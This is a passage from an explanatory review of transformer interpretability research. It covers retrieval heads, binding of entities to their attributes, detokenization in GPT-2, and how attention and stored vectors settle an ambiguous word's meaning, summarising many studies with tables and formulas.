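The hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more disabled, it wrote fluent but false answers, such as going to the beach. Disabling retrieval heads also lowered scores for questions about news articles by up to 23% and harmed step-by-step reasoning, which requires referring back to the question. Disabling them made little difference when a model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

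More recent work counts the heads at each generated token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that few are active at once, but that many take part at some point:

| Model | Active at an average step | Active at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 (1.3%) | 238 (23%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 (1.4%) | 149 (22%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 (1.8%) | 415 (36%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 (0.4%) | 172 (11%) |
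| Phi-4 Mini | 6.1 (0.8%) | 176 (23%) |

The last column probably overstates how many heads specialise in retrieval. A head counts as active only when it gives the right token its highest attention weight, so a small change can turn a hit into a miss. One chance hit is also enough to include a head.

Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that the active heads come mostly from a fixed group, although they argue otherwise. They measured overlap as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. For Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between the active heads and the 100 heads with the best average scores was 0.124. With 13 active heads, the highest possible overlap is 0.13, so about 95% of the active heads came from the top 100, which is a tenth of the model's heads.

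In an ablation test, Lin and colleagues first ran the model to see which heads attended to the right token, then disabled those heads and generated the token again. Disabling up to 20 of them at each step lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 100% to zero. Accuracy fell less when they disabled the same number of heads with the best average scores. This comparison favours their method, which selects the heads that have just attended to the right token, but the result still shows that the remaining heads can't fully replace them.

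Retrieval heads also matter in tasks other than finding a hidden sentence. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that work through a list of records while reasoning. It reports that, in both a Qwen and a Gemma model, disabling the heads that find the next relevant entry did more harm than disabling the same number of heads in the same layers.

However, the usual test counts only exact copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this test can miss heads that find a passage by meaning when the answer paraphrases the passage. The 3–6% figure is therefore best read as covering only copying heads.

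### Keeping attributes with the right entity

Sometimes several earlier words are the right type, and the model has to pick between them. To name Bob's favourite colour after "Alice likes red, Bob likes blue", the model has to keep each colour attached to the right person, which researchers call binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models attach a kind of label to each pair. "Alice" and "red" share the first label, and "Bob" and "blue" share the second. The label is itself a vector, which the model adds to the vector for the word:

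vector at "red" = f(red) + b₁, vector at "blue" = f(blue) + b₂

Here f is the part that represents the colour, and b₁ and b₂ are the labels for colours. Names have their own versions of the labels. If the model answers by matching labels, swapping b₁ and b₂ should make it answer that Alice likes blue.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this with people and the countries they live in, mainly in LLaMA 30B. They estimated the difference between the labels by averaging over 500 examples, then used it to swap them:

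| Labels swapped | Correct answers about the first person | Correct answers about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the people | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets restored the original pairs, so the answers became correct again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the swaps probably didn't just damage the model. Swapping the two people's positions in the positional encoding also made little difference. Once the labels are in place, the model seems to use them rather than the words' positions.

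Labels from some other tasks also worked. With three pairs, accuracy was 71% when the researchers replaced the labels with ones from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 31% when they used random vectors. But accuracy was only 47% for labels from a task with longer attributes, and in one question-answering task the models used a different method.

The label doesn't appear to give each entity a lasting record of its attributes. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports that in a Qwen model and a Pythia model, a probe could recover an entity's colours from that entity's vector only slightly better than it could recover another entity's colours. This advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that a model goes back to the original statement when a question requires it.

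### Lookup by order and by content

Most research after Feng and Steinhardt's suggested that the labels encode order of mention, so the question about Bob would lead the model to "second pair" and then to "blue". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) showed that using order works poorly in long lists, where models also look up entities by content.

They compared two texts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They took the vector at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the first. The new answer indicates what the vector contained:

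| Method of lookup | Information in the vector | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The person is Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

Models need the reflexive method because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens. The answer to "Who loves tea?" is "Tim", but "tea" comes after "Tim" in the text, so the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea". The model first has to find a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it.

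A vector that holds a pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from one that holds the answer "pie" itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that didn't appear in the first text. The model didn't answer "cod", which is the expected result if the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they inserted the vector one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod".

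With 20 groups of entities in Gemma 2 2B, order controlled the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The researchers described the mixture with a formula for the score of group i:

Yᵢ = w_P N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L[i = i_L] + w_R[i = i_R]

The first term is a bell curve centered on the group that order indicates, and its width σ is greatest when that group is near the middle of the list. Of the other two terms, one adds a fixed amount only to the group that the lexical method indicates, and the other adds a fixed amount only to the group that the reflexive method indicates.

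This formula scored about 0.95 for how closely it matched the model's answers, where 1 means identical probabilities. A version that used only order, with no blur, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. When the answer came last in its group, dropping the lexical term lowered the match from 0.94 to 0.75, while dropping the reflexive term barely changed it. The reverse was true when the answer came first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

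They also put filler text between the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical method had weakened, and order gave almost no useful information in the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models miss facts in the middle of a long text. Urrutia and colleagues' positional and content scores for the same base model fit this pattern less well, since content matching was strongest for the first statement. However, those scores measured attention in individual heads rather than the model's answer, which is what these results describe.

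### How associations form in training

Before a model can match by meaning, it has to learn which words go together. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived approximate formulas for a transformer's weights early in training. Their model has attention layers but no feedforward networks, and its weights start close to zero. According to the formulas, three statistics of the training text determine the first associations:

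- How often one token directly follows another, as "truck" follows "red".
- How similar the tokens before two words tend to be, which groups words with similar roles, such as "happy" and "sad".
- How often one word appears anywhere earlier when another comes next, as "pond" does before "fish".

The third statistic splits one point equally among the words before a given word, so each gets more when there are fewer of them. In "the pond contains fish", three words come before "fish", so this occurrence adds a third of a point to the link between "pond" and "fish", before an adjustment for how common "pond" is.

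In the formulas, the output weights begin to change at the first training step, the value weights at the second, and the attention weights at the third. The attention weights start last because attention can improve only once some tokens provide useful information.

At "contains", the model learns to attend to "pond" because "pond" helps predict "fish". The earlier word is related in meaning to the next word, but the current word may have little to do with either, which is easy to miss when looking at attention weights.

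Im and colleagues checked the formulas on a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 through 100 passes over the data. At ten times that rate, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35 nats. The formal guarantee covers only about five steps at the lower rate, so most of the support for the formulas comes from the experiment.

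Pythia 1.4B, which has feedforward networks and many heads per layer, also matched the predictions closely at first, except for the attention weights in its first layer, but diverged from the predictions as training continued. The researchers examined individual heads in three layers, and those in the middle layer began to differ from one another first. The theory explains how a model first links "fish" with "pond", but not how heads that match rhymes or labels develop later.

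### Why labels for single heads can mislead

An attention head can do more than one job, so naming it after one thing it attends to can leave out the others. The head for line widths, years and split words is an example. Its output is a vector with many directions, so it can write information about years in one direction and line widths in another, and later layers can distinguish them.

The opposite problem, attention superposition, occurs when one behaviour is spread over several heads. Suppose five heads at "bank" each give "river" a weight of 0.1 and use the rest of their attention for other tasks. Together they could copy as much from "river" as one head with a weight of 0.5. But a researcher who labelled each head by its strongest attention would miss the link to "river", and disabling any one head would remove only a fifth of the effect.

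Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, looked for signs that attention heads work together in an 18-layer model. They trained a replacement for one attention layer, made up of 100,000 features that could each move information using any mixture of the layer's heads. When each feature could use only one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. Single-head features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

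Jermyn and colleagues took this as significant evidence of attention superposition. However, some of the improvement may come simply from the greater flexibility of features that can combine heads. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, still suspected that some behaviours were spread over several heads but had no confirmed example from a real language model.

Ablation results are harder to interpret when a head has several functions. Disabling Haiku's line-width head to study line breaks would also remove its link between the two halves of "1776", so either loss could explain a change in the output.

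## How does context settle what a word means?

Attention gives the vector at "bank" a particular meaning by adding information from other words. A left-to-right model can only use earlier words, so "river" can change that vector in "the river bank" but not in "the bank by the river". In the second phrase, the model can only represent the resolved meaning at tokens after "bank".

### Joining the pieces of a split word

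When a word is split into several tokens, the model first has to combine them. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens", and neither piece is very informative alone. To combine them, an attention head at "iens" needs to favour tokens that are both nearby and a good match. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does this with the two halves of "interpretability".

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found both preferences in GPT-2's first layer by examining its weights, without running the model on any text. With e for a token's vector and p for its position vector, a first-layer score has the four parts described earlier, plus two from a fixed vector that GPT-2 adds to every query (again leaving out the scaling steps):

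sᵢⱼ = eᵢMeⱼ + pᵢMpⱼ + eᵢMpⱼ + pᵢMeⱼ + b·eⱼ + b·pⱼ

M combines the head's query and key matrices, and b comes from the fixed vector.

The first part, eᵢMeⱼ, measures how well two tokens match. Kamoda and colleagues calculated it for "iens" as the current token against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" scored highest and "Al" second, forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head matches "Jackson" with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it joins parts of names as well as parts of words.

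They also checked whether each head gives high scores to the tokens that most often come just before the current one in web text. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, head 7 averaged 0.88 and head 1 only 0.40. Head 1 mostly matches a token with identical copies of itself, which doesn't help join "sap" to "iens".

The preference for nearby tokens comes from the two parts that depend only on position. One of them, b·pⱼ, rises almost steadily through the text, which has the same effect as ALiBi's distance penalty. If the score rises by m per position, then:

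mj = mi − m(i − j)

The term mi doesn't affect the softmax because it is the same for every earlier token, which leaves a penalty of m for each token of distance. The other part, pᵢMpⱼ, oscillates but is also high for nearby positions. After softmax, the sum of the two concentrates attention on the nearest tokens, and the oscillation almost disappears.

On real web text, head 7's attention at position 500 followed this prediction. Head 1's did not, because its matching scores, which ranged from about −50 to 100, could easily outweigh position. Head 7 also tends to give rare tokens higher scores whatever the current token is (the rank correlation with frequency was −0.68). This may help it find the first piece of an unusual word among more common neighbours.

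The weights show where these heads attend, but not how the model combines the pieces. Kamoda and colleagues cite earlier studies that found neurons for whole compound words, so feedforward networks probably do much of the combining. The analysis also doesn't explain how GPT-2 avoids joining words that are already complete. It doesn't transfer directly to models with RoPE, which have no position vectors to separate out.

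### Do early layers deal mainly with nearby tokens?

If early layers deal mainly with nearby tokens, deleting everything further back should hardly change the vectors in those layers. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on passages from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They cut each passage down to its last few tokens and compared the residual stream at the final token with its state in the full passage. Before comparing the vectors, they subtracted the average vector over all tokens, because vectors share a large common part that makes any two look similar.

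With the last five tokens, the cosine similarity was high in the first layers, fell gradually over about ten layers and then roughly levelled off. With only the current token and a start marker, it was much lower even after the first layer, so the model already uses neighbouring tokens there. But even with ten tokens, the similarity was usually well short of 1. A similarity of 0.9 means the two vectors share only about 0.9², or 81%, of their content. The researchers called this a soft specialisation because some information from further back reaches even the early layers.

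The evidence for a specialisation is weaker than it looks, because the curve for ten tokens fell in the same layers as the curve for five. That early fall suggests that much of the information from more than ten tokens back also arrives in the early layers. The researchers' main claim was about text perhaps 100 tokens back, and testing it would require much longer cut-offs.

How much a token changed depended heavily on its type. After the first layer, with ten tokens of context, punctuation had changed most, common words such as "the" and "of" had changed noticeably, and ordinary words and word fragments had hardly changed. One likely reason is that a fragment must first be combined with its neighbours, while a comma can take in more distant text straight away.

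### Clues before and after the word

In "the bank by the river", a head at "river" can attend back to "bank", so the vector at "river" can represent a riverbank. Later tokens can attend to "river", "bank" or both. BERT doesn't need this step because its heads at "bank" can attend to "river" whether it comes before or after.

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, measured this difference with sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained classifiers to predict a property of one word, such as whether the subject is singular, from the model's vector for another word. With the original GPT, the classifiers did no better than chance at any position before the word in question, but they recovered the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from positions after it. With BERT, they recovered information from positions on both sides, although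 they identified the subject's gender from other words only about 75% of the time.

Klafka and Ettinger repeated the test with fixed word vectors that ignore context, to check that the classifiers weren't guessing from the words themselves. With these vectors, the classifiers performed at chance everywhere except at the word in question. They also increased the distances between words by adding "who was hungry" after the subject and "angry and competent" before the object. The patterns for GPT and BERT stayed similar, so they didn't depend on the words being next to each other.

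Oddly, GPT's vector at the object noun contained more information about the subject than about the object. These vectors came from the last layer, which a left-to-right model uses to predict the next token. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) trained the same architecture on the same text, once as a left-to-right model and once as a BERT-style model. In the left-to-right model, information about the current token declined from layer to layer. In the BERT-style model, it declined and then rose again in the top two layers, because that model has to predict the token at the current position. So the last layer of a left-to-right model may be a poor place to look for the current word's meaning.

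Repeating the text gets around the causal mask. In "The bank by the river. The bank by the river.", the second "bank" can attend to the first "river". *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) tested this in Mistral 7B with sentences that began identically and ended differently. The vectors for the shared beginning were necessarily identical in the first copy, but in the second copy they differed according to the ending.

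*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that when the second copy couldn't attend to the first, the average score on four tests of sentence similarity fell from 68.00 to 54.25, while a control mask left it at 67.89. These tests average the vectors over a whole sentence, so the drop shows that later words help to interpret earlier ones in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect on ambiguous words.

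### Heads that attend to the clue

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the attention heads that bring in clues to a word's meaning from earlier in the sentence. They used Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. Their 504 sentence pairs contained ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They left out ambiguous verbs because the clue came after the verb, as in "broke the promise".

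Rivière and Trott measured how well the distances between a model's vectors explained people's ratings of how related the two uses of each noun were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in ratings for the 14-million-parameter model, 52% for the 410-million version and 60% for the best model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. The corresponding figure for agreement between people was 64%. In the 14-million model, most of the improvement came within the first 4.2 billion tokens of training, when two heads in layer 3 also began to attend strongly to the clue.

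By the end of training, one of these heads gave the clue an average weight of 0.76. But the clue was always the word just before the noun, so a previous-token head would get the same result. Rivière and Trott therefore ran three further checks:

- They subtracted each head's average attention to previous tokens in general from its attention to the clue.
- They put words between the clue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb".
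- They used clues of other kinds, such as the verb in "He swung the bat".

In the smallest model, the head with a weight of 0.76 still favoured the clue after the subtraction, but when "sort of" came in between, it mostly attended to "of". The other head kept attending to the clue across the gap, but by the end of training it no longer favoured the clue significantly more than previous tokens in general. The heads that responded to verbs were mostly different ones. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that attended to the clue across the gap, whether the clue was a noun, a verb or a modifier.

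Rivière and Trott then set the selected heads' query and key matrices to zero, so the heads could no longer choose which tokens to attend to. In the smallest model, this removed about 21 percentage points more of the original score than doing the same to other heads in that layer. In the larger model, disabling heads that had done well on the checks made almost no difference, and none in the layer whose vectors best matched people's ratings. This model has 384 heads, so others can probably do the same work. The study didn't test whether these heads respond to ambiguity in particular. They might attend to "marinated" just as strongly from "pork", which isn't ambiguous.

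### Which words take in the most context?

Words with vague meanings seem to depend more on context than specific ones do. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 800 words in ten models. They first measured how much information each word carries on its own, by asking the model 150 questions about it (such as its gender) and comparing the answers with the average for all the words. Then they put each word into the same 128 sentence templates and measured how much its vector varied.

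The vectors of words that carried less information varied more between sentences, which suggests that they depended more on context. The result held when the researchers compared only words with the same number of tokens. It also fits DeepMind's finding that cutting off distant text changed the vectors of common words more than those of ordinary ones.

A context word also has more effect when it suits the word it precedes. Cho and colleagues put two words side by side, as in "Newton, he", and measured how much the first changed the model's representation of the second. Male names changed "he" more than "she", and nouns for people changed "who" more than "which". Because the words were adjacent, this part of the study doesn't show how the effect changes with distance.

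To find out what a head matches, they rewrote its scores as a sum over pairs of directions built into its query and key matrices:

sᵢⱼ = (1/√d) Σ λₙ (xᵢ · qₙ)(xⱼ · kₙ), with the sum running over every pair n

A pair adds a lot to the score only if its strength, λₙ, is high, the current token's vector has a large component along qₙ, and the earlier token's vector has a large component along kₙ. In Llama 3.2 1B, one head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween". An automatic method labelled one of the head's query directions as festivals and the matching key direction as months, holidays and seasonal events. When the researchers set that pair's λ to zero, the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" weakened.

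This is good evidence that the pair helps direct the head's attention. The labels are less reliable, because such methods can give plausible descriptions even of random directions, as Cho and colleagues point out. They also measured the change in attention, not whether the model then treated the pumpkin as a decoration or a vegetable.

### How meanings separate through the layers

*ICA Lens* (2026) follows four uses of "bank" in one paragraph. Later layers add components related to finance and companies as the word's four vectors separate.

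In a larger study, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared vectors for the same word in two sentences. They measured the cosine distance between them, which is 0 when they point the same way. In a separate test, they moved the word's vector from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens then matched those of the sentence it came from. These are the results for words with unrelated meanings:

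| Model | Layers | Distance between vectors | Matching predictions after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Early | 0.07 | 34% |
| | Middle | 0.22 | 77–79% |
| | Late | 0.17 | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Early | 0.48 | 28–34% |
| | Middle | 0.55 | 73–78% |
| | Late | 0.48 | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Early | 0.38 | 23–24% |
| | Middle | 0.63 | 66–69% |
| | Late | 0.42 | 95% |

The high match in the late layers is almost inevitable, because replacing the vector just before the model makes its prediction replaces nearly everything the prediction depends on. Scott and colleagues nevertheless emphasise these layers, where the vectors move closer together even though the predictions differ most.

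A swap in the earlier layers had little effect, because the original predictions could already overlap by up to 40% and later heads could still bring in the surrounding sentence. By the middle layers, the vector contained most of the context that determined the prediction.

It is less certain whether the distances reflect meaning. In one test sentence, "The bank of the river was muddy", the vector at "bank" can't contain anything from "river", which comes later. Its distance from the vector at "bank" in "I need to go to the bank" must therefore come from the different openings. Many other pairs compared a noun with a verb, such as the animal "bear" and "couldn't bear", so the two uses differed in grammar as well as meaning.

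As a control, Scott and colleagues reordered sentences, so that "The cat chased the mouse" became "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance between the two versions of a word was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for the ambiguous words. However, the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the ambiguous pairs come from unrelated sentences, so a better control would be an unambiguous word in two unrelated sentences.

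*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) gives more specific evidence from neurons in GPT-2 that respond more to one meaning of a word than to another. Across 53 words, replacing these neurons' activity with its average raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with the meaning they respond to more and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Doing the same to neurons that didn't distinguish the meanings had little effect on either. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the difference in effect between the two kinds of neuron was much smaller.

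### Where models store the result

When a clue comes after an ambiguous word, the last token of the phrase or sentence is a natural place to store the combined meaning, since it comes after all the others. For example, Kamoda and colleagues cite a study in which models built a representation of the name "Beats Music" in their early layers. Der and colleagues cite studies that found combined meanings stored at the last tokens of names and at full stops.

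A model's vectors at the end of a sentence also reflect which meaning the context has selected. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) compares these vectors with and without an added word that settles an ambiguity. The added word changed the vectors mainly in the middle layers. A word that only made a general term more specific, as "dog" does for "animal", had no such clear effect.

A model may store information at these positions without using it. The closest test for words and names of several tokens comes from Feucht and colleagues, who ablated the heads that attend to the ends of words. This harmed translation but not the copying of random tokens. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence that models use what they store at punctuation, from GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion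 parameters.

Researchers found a single direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative words. When they swapped only the part of the vectors along this direction between positive and negative film reviews, Pythia 1.4B's classification reversed in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

The researchers could then remove sentiment from a chosen token while leaving the token in the text. If u is a vector of length 1 along the sentiment direction, the simplest way is:

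x′ = x − (x · u)u

If the sentiment direction u is (1, 0), for example, removing it turns the vector (3, 4) into (0, 4). Removing sentiment everywhere eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on one-sentence film reviews, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. With chance at 50%, a model that had classified every review correctly would fall to 62% and 82% accuracy, respectively. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have stored it there and used it later. The commas stayed in place, so the drop didn't come from unfamiliar text or shifted positions.

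Ordinary nouns can also store such information. With prompts like "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", heads in GPT-2 Small copied sentiment from "incredible" and "enjoyed" to the second "movie". Heads at the last token then drew on both this stored sentiment and the two original words.

Models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, GPT-2's later layers depended heavily on it, but in a DeepSeek model the vectors at punctuation marks were enough to answer questions only in the first and last layers, and necessary only in the first. None of these ablations involved an ambiguous word whose clue came later. A direct test would be to erase the later-layer vectors at "river" in "the bank by the river" and check whether the model still continues as if the bank were beside water.
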